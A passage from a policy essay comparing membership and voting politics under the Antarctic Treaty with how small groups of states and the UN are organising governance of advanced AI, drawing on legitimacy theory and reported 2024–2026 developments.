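Observer status has proved less attractive than this history might suggest. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records that 15 non-consultative parties, about half of those entitled to go, attended that year's meeting in Hiroshima.

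The parties have been slower to release their documents. They published their final reports and recommendations even in the 1980s, but readers could wait a long time for them. In August 2024, eleven weeks after the Kochi meeting, the Japanese lawyer Akiho Shibata noted that its report was still not publicly available. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, reports that the Hiroshima minutes appeared in less than a month, possibly a record, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pressed for faster publication. The General Assembly had not debated Antarctica for more than twenty years by then, so the credit belongs mainly to those three governments. The negotiations remain closed, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the parties agreed on no new rules to open their meetings to scrutiny.

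The permanent secretariat opened in Buenos Aires in 2004, twenty years after Antigua and Barbuda had proposed one. Antigua wanted an office housed within the UN, while the parties created one that answers to them. They had practical reasons to want it, since the environmental protocol had given them a standing committee to support and more reports to circulate. Until 2001, Britain resisted having the office in Argentina, which caused part of the delay. The secretariat met one of the critics' requests, but this sequence of events doesn't show that the parties created it because of the critics.

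### Malaysia joins without a vote

Malaysia took much longer than India to join the treaty, and it gained less. *If you can’t beat ‘em, join ‘em* (Chiang, Ferrar and colleagues, 2012), a student report on Malaysia's accession, traces the country's move toward joining to 1996, when New Zealand offered Malaysian scientists the use of Scott Base, its Antarctic station. Malaysia's cabinet approved the research in November 1997, and the work began in 1999. By early 2012, Malaysian scientists had carried out about 60 projects with several countries.

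Australia also took Malaysian scientists to Antarctica as guests, and Argentina planned to work with them. All three hosts were claimant states, whose territorial claims Malaysia had rejected at the UN. They had an obvious interest in getting their best-known critic to work with them, and they could easily spare a few places at a station.

Mahathir visited the Antarctic Peninsula in the southern summer of 2001–02. In August 2002 the Australian Antarctic Division and the Malaysian Academy of Sciences signed a cooperation agreement. That year the consultative parties invited Malaysia to observe their meeting in Warsaw, the first time they had invited a state outside the treaty. Azizan Abu Samah, the head of Malaysia's Antarctic research programme, attended. Jackson, who managed treaty affairs for the Australian Antarctic Division, wrote in *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting* that the invitation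 showed how much importance the parties placed on encouraging interested states to join.

Mahathir retired in 2003 and recommended the following year that Malaysia join the treaty, as Tepper and Haward record. Malaysia proposed taking the item off the UN agenda in 2005, but that year its delegate Hamidon still described Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind, according to Chiang and colleagues.

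Malaysia joined on 31 October 2011, 29 years after Mahathir's speech, and accepted the environmental protocol in 2016. It still has no vote or station. Bernama's *Malaysia makes significant progress in science and governance of Antarctica* (2021) lists Britain, New Zealand, Chile, Japan and South Korea among the countries Malaysian researchers have relied on for access. The national research foundation, YPASM, helps scientists find places on other countries' expeditions.

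In January 2024 the deputy director of Malaysia's National Antarctic Research Centre argued in the New Straits Times that the country should aim for consultative status, which he said would mainly require a base of its own. He put the foundation's grants and fellowships since 2012 at more than eight million ringgit (about 1.7 million US dollars), far less than it costs to build and run a station. Malaysia has now been a party to the treaty for fifteen years without a part in its decisions, an arrangement its ambassador objected to in 1983 as "accession without representation".

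### Persuasion or absorption

The critics' objections may have weakened because they had less to object to after learning more about the treaty, gaining access to its science and seeing the parties ban mining. Another possible explanation is that the consultative parties admitted the countries most able to lead an opposition, which left the rest without leaders.

India's case supports the idea of absorption. The treaty parties accepted India faster than they accepted any other state, before it had a permanent station and just as the General Assembly was about to discuss them. The Christian Science Monitor described admitting more countries as a way "to co-opt third-world opposition", but the American diplomat it was quoting said only that "one can imagine Mexico, China, Nigeria being admitted" in future. China gained a vote two years later, but Mexico and Nigeria have never joined the treaty,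 so if Washington had a plan to recruit the leading developing countries, it made little progress.

The word "absorbed" also makes India sound more passive than it was. Its government had decided to go to Antarctica before anyone tried to recruit it, and it wanted the vote. Brazil had belonged to the treaty since 1975. The consultative parties only had to stop making the two countries wait, because neither needed to be persuaded to join them.

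The treaty's voting members never gave Malaysia a vote, so they did not win its support that way. Persuasion is a better explanation for its change of course. The mining ban removed Malaysia's strongest complaint, and Chiang and colleagues cite the Malaysian scholar Hamzah's view that the ban gave it a "good exit strategy" from the UN campaign. Malaysian scientists' success in Antarctica then made it easier to win over politicians at home. However, these scientists could reach the continent only through the countries that Malaysia had been criticizing. That access informed them, but it also gave them a reason to want good relations with those countries, and we cannot separate the two effects.

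Most of the other critics have not joined the treaty or publicly changed their minds about it. Pakistan joined in 2012, shortly after Malaysia, but Antigua and Barbuda, Bangladesh, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Zambia still have not. Any UN member can join without permission, so at least a few of them might have done so if the treaty's merits had persuaded them. They may have lost interest once the ban on mining ended any prospect of sharing the income from it.

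The absorption argument is therefore strongest for 1983 to 1985, when India's switch of sides helped deny Malaysia the backing of the Non-Aligned Movement. It explains much less about why the campaign ended twenty years later, when Malaysia had its own reasons to stop and no other government wanted to take its place.

### Canada, Belarus and Türkiye

No applicant has gained a vote since the Czech Republic did in 2014, the longest gap since the sixteen years before Poland's admission. States still join the treaty without a vote, as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did in 2024.

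Belarus joined the treaty in 2006 and applied for consultative status in 2019. Canada joined in 1988 and applied in 2021. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *ATCM XLV Final Report* shows that their cases were nearly opposite. Belarus told the 2023 meeting that it had begun building its own station in 2015 and had sent 15 seasonal expeditions. Canada had no station, but its researchers had written about 1,500 journal articles on Antarctica and the Southern Ocean. The United States, which keeps the treaty's records, confirmed that both had complied with the 2017 guidelines on applications. This probably meant only that their paperwork was in order, since the parties went on to disagree about the science.

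At that meeting some parties supported Belarus and others said its research was not substantial enough. Canada saw that nobody's position had changed since 2022 and asked to postpone its own case for a year.

The parties gave more explicit reasons at Kochi in 2024. *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata 2024) reproduces the agreed report, in which "many Parties" said they did not expect agreement on Belarus "under current political circumstances". Others questioned the quality and range of Belarus's science. Some parties objected that Canada had reported few activities in Antarctica itself.

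The political background was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Belarus supported. Ukraine has had a vote since 2004. It and 17 other parties rejected Belarus's bid for a vote at Kochi, according to figures from Ukraine's national Antarctic centre reported by Diplomatic Courier. The centre's head cited Belarus's support for the war and its Antarctic research with institutions in occupied Crimea. Klaus Dodds, a specialist in Antarctic politics, told CBC in June 2025 that Russia was blocking Canada because it wanted Belarus to gain a vote alongside Canada. China has also opposed Canada's bid.

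The consensus rule lets a government block an applicant with even a weak objection, and without giving its real reason. It can say that the applicant's research is not "substantial", and the applicant has no court or panel to appeal to. The stated objections to Canada and Belarus do have some basis, since Article IX requires research in Antarctica and Canada does much of its work from a distance.

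The consensus rule allowed Russia and China to keep Canada out, but made little difference to Belarus. If 18 of the 29 parties rejected Belarus in 2024, it would have lost under simple majority rule as well. Canada would probably have passed even a three-quarters vote, which requires 22 parties, unless at least six more governments shared Russia and China's objections.

In 2025 the parties met in Milan and again reached no consensus on Canada or Belarus, according to the *Host Country Communique* (2025) from Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Türkiye had also applied by the time of the Hiroshima meeting in May 2026, for which Japan asked the parties to judge each application on its merits, not as part of a package. Odessa Journal reports that Ukraine supported Canada and Türkiye but wanted to postpone Belarus. None of the three succeeded. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under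 the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) says that Russia still questioned Canada's record, and that there were also doubts about how visible Belarus's research was and how much it depended on Russia. The Lowy Institute thought Türkiye had come close in private talks. Neither source names the government that withheld its agreement. Colombia also sought consultative status, but procedural problems delayed its request until the next meeting, in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

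Political objections to applicants predate this war. Diplomatic Courier reports that Venezuela's several bids after 2014 failed largely because South American governments were concerned about its domestic politics. Ferrada argues that at Kochi the parties put a political reason in the official record for the first time.

Shibata considers that a dangerous precedent. When the parties designed the procedure in 1977, Britain wanted to call it "admission", while the United States preferred "acknowledgement" of the fact that the applicant had done the science, and the parties adopted the American word. Some governments have since tried to justify refusing Belarus by citing Article X, which commits parties to discourage activities in Antarctica that conflict with the treaty, and the treaty's references to the UN Charter. Shibata calls this reasoning "extremely tenuous". If it were accepted, a consultative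 party could use it against any applicant accused of violating human rights or another principle of the Charter.

He would apply the precedent only when one consultative party has attacked another and the applicant is helping the attacker. That limit seems sensible, but members would still be treated more leniently than applicants, which he also considers unfair. Russia started the war and has kept its vote, just as South Africa kept its vote under apartheid. A government's conduct outside Antarctica can therefore keep it from gaining a vote, but no member has ever lost its vote over such conduct.

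A station built mainly to gain a vote is therefore a doubtful investment for Malaysia. Belarus has built a station and is still waiting for a vote.

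## AI governance by small groups of states and the UN alternative

No treaty gives a group of states the right to make rules for advanced AI, but the governments closest to the technology already discuss it in groups of their own choosing. Very few countries have much of the hardware needed to develop it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. An AI governance club of just these two countries could therefore cover about 90 percent of that computing power.

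### The G7 and the testing institutes

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The group grew out of economic summits in the 1970s and took up AI because its leaders were already meeting, not because members had been selected for their AI industries. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process. By the end of October its members had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Under the voluntary code, developers should look for dangerous capabilities before release, share information about incidents and guard their systems against theft. Since 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has published companies' own reports on how they apply the code.

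Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved* (2025) describes the group as a voluntary framework and reports that Malaysia is a member. Members support principles that the G7 wrote, much as a new party to the Antarctic Treaty accepts rules it had no vote on, though the Hiroshima principles are not binding.

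The process seems to have become less important. Officials updated the companies' reporting framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian, France, a month later, according to Tanner and colleagues. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, but most governments did not attend the summit. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral met the leaders there at a working lunch.

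The second small group brings together public bodies that test AI models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and in December 2025 became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most had a testing institute or were setting one up. Kenya was the only African founder, and China was not a founding member.

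The network's members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, including tests of models in several languages and of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They do not approve models or limit what companies may build. They also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, which companies grant to individual institutes. The American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A member without such agreements can help improve the tests but has little say over when anyone uses them.

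### Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China come closest to a club based on capability, since each government takes part because of what its companies can build. On 19 May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, and its spokesperson called the two countries "leading AI powers" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

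American officials had described a fairly narrow purpose for the talks. During the Beijing summit, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to stop hostile non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also said that the United States had to keep its lead over China, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead.

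Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. By the end of that week the two sides had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes these terms from Reuters.

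In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would concern "super intelligence", a term for AI that far exceeds human ability. Officials would share practices for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), neither side had committed to slowing development. A week later, the November round had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

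These are modest arrangements for the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power. Other countries could benefit if a warning arrives in time, but the announced terms do not give them a seat or require the United States or China to tell them about an incident.

Each power also leads a wider group. The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, an initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including Argentina, Kazakhstan, Panama and the European Union, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Its declaration is not binding, but members can expect practical benefits. The State Department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. A country without an AI laboratory can still be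 useful to the group because of its mines or harbours.

In 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the same conference, most of them from the Global South. These are probably the other signatories. Chinese officials present the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Most of its members cannot build the most advanced systems, so it is not a club of capable states, but China would be by far its most capable member.

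### Three proposals for a stronger agreement

Researchers have proposed agreements that would do much more than any of these. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, adapts Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", which offered civilian nuclear technology in return for safeguards. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, uses the satellite organization Intelsat as a pattern for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) to stop the race altogether.

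| | O'Keefe | MacAskill and Hadshar | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Regulate advanced AI and share its benefits | Build AGI jointly | Halt work towards superintelligence |
| Entry test | Regulating advanced AI at home | Investing in the project, as in Intelsat | Accepting the limits and inspection |
| Who decides | The United States and its allies lead; no voting formula | Votes in proportion to investment, as in Intelsat | A coalition led by the United States and China |
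| Pressure on non-members | Controls on exports of chips and cloud computing | Mainly the cost of staying out | No AI chips; sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |
| Offer to other states | A share in the benefits of safe systems | Use of the product, and a vote for those that invest | Continued use of existing, safe AI |

O'Keefe's plan depends on the dominance of the United States and its allies in the supply of advanced chips. They could refuse to sell chips to any country that would not regulate its developers. He pairs this threat with a promise to share the benefits broadly, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. A country with no advanced AI industry could easily meet his entry test, because it would have very little to regulate.

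Intelsat shows how a leading state can share control without giving it up. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States held 61 percent of the votes, but for the most important decisions it needed the support of partners holding another 12.5 percent. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join. Votes were based on investment, and the American share later fell well below half as other countries invested more. This formula is predictable and lets newcomers gain influence, but it gives a poor country a very small vote, however much the product might affect it.

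Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that the leading models had already far exceeded when they wrote. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them, since the parties would not trust one another. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their proposal also treats outsiders the most harshly of the three. A state could not escape the limits by declining to sign, because they reason that one country outside the agreement could create the danger its members had agreed to avoid.

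None of the three formally requires members to be able to build advanced AI, but the founders would be states with chips, money or leading developers, and they would settle the main terms before other states joined. O'Keefe, like Scher and colleagues, would also withhold chips from states that refused those terms, so joining would not be fully voluntary.

### Why keep the group small

Supporters of small groups point to the concentration of computing power. If two countries have 90 percent of it, an agreement between them could remove most of the immediate risk, while an agreement among the other 191 UN members could not. This is a strong reason to include both countries, but not to exclude others unless their presence would prevent an agreement.

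Supporters of AI governance by a small group of states think small groups agree faster. The G7 needed about five months to produce its code of conduct. At the UN, 22 months passed between the General Assembly's decision to hold a dialogue on AI, in September 2024, and the dialogue's first session, in July 2026. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij supports the UN process but acknowledges that the inclusiveness that makes it legitimate also makes substantive agreement harder.

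The comparison makes the small groups look somewhat better than they are. The G7 agreed quickly on a code, but companies could ignore it, and the members were already allies. Having only two members does not help much when they are rivals. The United States and China took four months, from May to September 2026, to get from agreeing on a dialogue to agreeing when its next round would be.

The third argument for limited membership is confidentiality, but governments can restrict access to test results without restricting membership. At the Geneva dialogue, the journalist Maria Ressa described an AI model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. She said the same capability could be used to find flaws and repair them or to exploit them (United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). A full account of such a test could help an attacker, so circulating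 it to 193 governments would be reckless. The International Atomic Energy Agency, however, has about 180 member states and still keeps much of its inspection data confidential. Most rules on who must test a model, and what should happen if it fails, could be public.

### The states outside

In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which counted the countries taking part in seven of the main international AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the principles of the OECD and the G20, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Seven countries had taken part in all of them. Another 118, about three-fifths of the UN's membership and most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none.

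Only G7 countries could have joined all seven initiatives, because one was a G7 statement, so the number that did is less significant than it seems. The figure of 118 states that joined none is more informative, though most of the initiatives were declarations and sets of principles. These states had no part in the discussions where others settled the vocabulary and priorities of AI governance, but they had not yet lost a say in binding rules. The count is also two years old, and groups such as Pax Silica and the Chinese organization have since brought in governments that are not usually included.

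### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly responded on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*), creating two bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where every member state can discuss it with companies, academics and civil society.

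The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed all 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 member states did not vote.

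Inquirer reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The United States therefore could not count on its partners in the G7 or the testing network to join it in opposing a UN role. They had little reason to do so, because a panel that only summarizes research does not threaten the work of either group.

The panel's co-chairs, Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July. They left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the evidence. But in his speech, Bengio said that commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictated the direction of AI and that "most of the world is left to watch from the sidelines".

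The dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. The United States took part at working level, with Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, speaking about adoption and economic growth. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks. He also said that the dialogue concerned civilian AI. It therefore left out military uses, even though governments' fear of falling behind in them is one of the main obstacles to any agreement.

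The meeting did not produce a negotiated text. El Salvador and Estonia, which chaired it, issued an 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of emerging agreement, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office:

- AI can do much for development if governments weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
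- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it.

All of this is hard to object to, and none of it requires a government to change what it does. The EJIL article, by three legal scholars, found that the national statements contained very little about where states might deal with threats to peace and security. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 did not. The scholars thought universal access to AI was the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

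The consultations before the meeting support the same conclusion. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. For many governments, the urgent problem is that they have too little AI. That weakens the claim that a universal forum would concentrate on the dangers of the most powerful systems. It also suggests that a club could win over many of these governments by offering them access to technology.

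The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority subjects. By November 2026 the new chairs were planning the months leading up to it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Assembly has given the panel's members three-year terms, but so far it has authorized only this one further session of the dialogue.

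### Who can bind a developer

No international body described so far can order a government or a company to do anything, whether it is a small group (the G7, the testing network, the American–Chinese dialogue and Pax Silica) or one of the two UN bodies. The small groups' advantage over the UN is that their members have authority over the companies concerned.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights binds only the states that ratify it, and it leaves most of the detail to them. Companies mainly face obligations under the laws of the places where they operate. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest example, although the EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems by 16 months. China also has binding domestic rules on AI services.

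The United States relies on the consent of AI developers to test their models. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Because the United States does not require its companies to submit to testing, it cannot credibly promise China or any other government that they will.

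### What governments say they want

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", and objected to bureaucracy and centralized control (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He had taken the same position at the UN in September 2025, where the United States was alone in pushing back against the new dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. US talks with China show that the United States will discuss the risks of AI with a foreign government if it can choose the government and control the agenda.

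China supports the UN but also pursues the alternatives. Its delegate voted for the panel and urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In Geneva its ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China can therefore speak for developing countries at the UN and negotiate elsewhere as one of two leading powers. It has not had to choose between these roles, because nobody has yet proposed a UN rule that would restrict Chinese developers.

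India has tried to gather as many governments as possible around general commitments. It hosted the New Delhi summit, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the declaration (Common Dreams). India also attended the G7 summit in June as a partner. It has access to the smaller group and an interest in widening it, much as it did with Antarctica after 1983.

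Malaysia seems to want to join every AI governance group that will admit it, and it is not leading a campaign against AI clubs. It already belonged to the G7's Friends Group when its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, spoke at China's governance meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. In New Delhi he argued for a "modular" framework for South-East Asia, because the region's countries are at very different stages and one set of rules would not suit them all (Twentytwo13's *Gobind* (2026)). He has also spoken of a more equitable global system (Sarawak Tribune's *Malaysia committed to equitable global AI system* (2026)).

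The broadest objection to governance by the most capable states comes from the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the UN that includes India and Malaysia and often speaks jointly with China. In its statement to the Geneva dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) called the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" and said that AI governance could not succeed if only the most technologically capable shaped it. The South Centre, a research organization of developing countries, likewise rejected decisions by "a handful of large economies alone" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which also asked for benefit-sharing.

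The Group of 77 made a more limited request: permanent programmes to build capacity, voluntary financing, practical partnerships through the dialogue, and better coordination among UN agencies. It did not ask for a UN authority to license advanced models, or for a vote on what American and Chinese companies may build. It also insisted on respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning each government's freedom to choose its own policies. A UN regulator strong enough to restrain the leading developers would reduce that freedom for every member, including the countries that want more say.

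## Where the Antarctic record fits an AI club and where it does not

Other writers have used the Antarctic Treaty as a model. Musto recommended it to the governments that manage the Arctic. According to *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, the United States at first regarded arms control in Antarctica as an isolated case, but officials soon saw uses for it elsewhere. Later initiatives drew broad inspiration from the treaty, though differences between regions limited what they could copy. Kelly, in *Antarctica beyond Consensus*, treats the continent as an example of governing before rivalry and environmental pressure cause a breakdown, but warns that states increasingly use the consensus rule to delay and block decisions.

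Extending the comparison to AI is an inference, and the experience of arms control suggests that general lessons will transfer better than particular rules.

### Four tests of legitimacy

UN delegates disagreed about whether the consultative parties had a right to make the rules for Antarctica. Political theorists have long disagreed about where such a right comes from, and four of their answers match arguments the delegates made.

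John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody may hold political power over others without their consent. John Stuart Mill thought people needed a voice because others will overlook their interests unless they can defend them (*Considerations on Representative Government*, 1861). Plato's *Republic* argues for competence by comparing the state to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has learned to navigate. Thomas Hobbes judged rulers by results, arguing in *Leviathan* (1651) that subjects owe obedience only as long as their ruler can protect them.

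In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) consider what gives bodies such as the World Trade Organization a right to rule, as opposed to a reputation for having one. They think the consent of states is not enough, because a government that abuses its own citizens cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it, and a weak country hardly agrees freely if staying out would harm it badly. They presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but do not consider even that consent sufficient.

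They reject giving everyone in the world an equal say, because no global public or political structure exists to support it. Instead, they want institutions to answer to the people their rules affect. They write that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

Their nearest equivalent to competence is "institutional integrity". If an institution persistently departs from its own procedures or goals, the people running it are probably untrustworthy or grossly incompetent. Their test for results is comparative. An institution should provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better without excessive transition costs.

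Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, propose a fairly typical AI governance club. They would divide the summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 into two tracks. Track 1 would govern the most advanced systems. Its entry criteria could include a country's AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, experts and regulations. Leading AI companies would also take part, at least as observers. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with a wider set of countries that the host invited or Track 1 members proposed.

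The verdicts in the table are inferences from the Antarctic record and the text of the proposal. None of the theorists made them.

| Test | Antarctic Treaty in 1959 | Antarctic Treaty today | AI club proposed by Velasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Partly met: the twelve agreed, and the treaty did not bind anyone else | Better met: 58 states have joined, though latecomers had to accept the existing rules | Met for members; other countries would use systems shaped by rules they had not accepted |
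| Voice for those affected | Not met: only the twelve had a vote | Partly met: 29 states vote, 29 may speak, and 135 UN members have no seat | Weak: Track 1 decides, and other states need an invitation to Track 2 |
| Competence | Met for science and work on the continent | Met for science, doubtful for admissions, where politics can outweigh research | Met for building AI, less certain for judging its effects in other societies |
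| Good results | Promising but unproven | Strong on peace and mining, weaker on recent conservation | Some early commitments, but no long record |

The Antarctic Treaty's main weakness, in 1959 and now, is how little say it gives outsiders. Its good results have strengthened its claim to legitimacy more than any change in who votes, but they took decades to appear. A new AI club would have to ask outsiders for the same trust without such a record.

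The AI proposal is more closed than the treaty in one respect. Any UN member can join the treaty, but a country would need an invitation to join Track 2. Private companies would also have a place in the core group before most governments did.

### What carries over

The Antarctic research test required countries to show capability before they could vote, and governments built stations to meet it. IPS Journal's *Earth's last ownerless territory* calls Antarctic science a "political currency" that secures a seat at the table. A capability test for an AI club could have the same effect. If advanced models earned a country a seat, a government that wanted influence over safety rules would have a reason to help its companies build them. That would be more harmful than building an unnecessary research station, which does limited local damage, because an additional competitor in advanced AI would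 make restraint harder for all the others.

The early members of a club also write its rules before most countries can take part. Countries that became independent after 1959 found a finished treaty and twelve founders with permanent votes. Velasco and colleagues propose reviewing the AI entry criteria periodically, which is an improvement, but Track 1 would also choose the summits' hosts and set its own agenda. Countries that joined later would probably find the main definitions and procedures already in place.

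*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that a club of aligned countries can make decisions more easily but may have more trouble enlisting others later. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* predicts instead that once the United States and China lead, "the rest of the world will follow". The Antarctic record only partly supports this prediction. After the two superpowers and ten other states signed in 1959, 46 more joined over more than sixty years, and most countries stayed out. Such slow growth was workable for Antarctica but probably would not be for an agreement to contain a fast-moving technology.

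Countries that a club leaves out have a reason to go to the UN, where they have the votes. Malaysia did so over Antarctica in 1983, and the Group of 77 now makes a similar case for handling AI at the UN. But the UN already has a panel and dialogue on AI, while no AI club has binding rules. The founders of such a club could not tell the General Assembly that a working system already covered the subject, as the consultative parties did. If they boycotted the UN discussions, they would risk repeating the consultative parties' mistake of giving up influence over the texts.

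A club can weaken this opposition by admitting its most capable critics, as the consultative parties did with India. The G7 already involves India and Malaysia in some of its work, although neither was leading a campaign against the G7. Such invitations give the invited countries more of a voice, but they help the countries still outside only if the new member keeps speaking for them. India largely stopped doing so at the UN after it became a consultative party.

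### Where AI is different

Antarctica has no permanent population, which made it easier for Britain to argue that the consultative parties' rules mainly restricted the parties themselves. People almost everywhere use AI or live with other people's use of it. A decision about which languages a safety test should cover, or which countries may buy a powerful model, directly affects people whose governments had no part in it. Excluded countries therefore have a much stronger claim to a voice over AI than they had over Antarctica.

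The value of Antarctic minerals was also mostly hypothetical. Governments could postpone the question of ownership in 1959 and ban mining in 1991 without closing any mines. AI companies are already selling their product, so limits on it would immediately reduce their income, and states without access would also lose out immediately. The twelve signatories' most successful technique, setting aside the question that divided them, would therefore cause much greater losses if applied to AI.

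Antarctic stations belonged mostly to governments, so a promise by those governments covered most of what happened on the continent. In AI, private companies hold much of the capability, and the United States still tests their models only with their consent. Velasco and colleagues therefore have good reason to include the companies. But this would give the businesses that the rules are supposed to restrain a place in the discussion, much as seating oil companies at the Antarctic minerals talks would have done.

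The last difference is that countries outside an AI club would have more power than those outside the Antarctic Treaty did. A country without ships could do little to Antarctica, and the consultative parties could ignore the Assembly's votes because they ran the stations. A country outside an AI club, however, might develop or obtain an advanced model. Some of the research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also finds that software, which spreads easily and changes quickly, is harder to monitor than nuclear material. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more countries may be that any effective regime will have to be global.

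Outsiders' power could win them better terms, or it could tempt the club to use force against them. Scher and colleagues propose a chip embargo and, as a last resort, sabotage. Those measures would be much less consensual than the Antarctic Treaty, whose members could put pressure on outsiders but never claimed that the treaty bound countries that hadn't joined.

### Two cases from 2026

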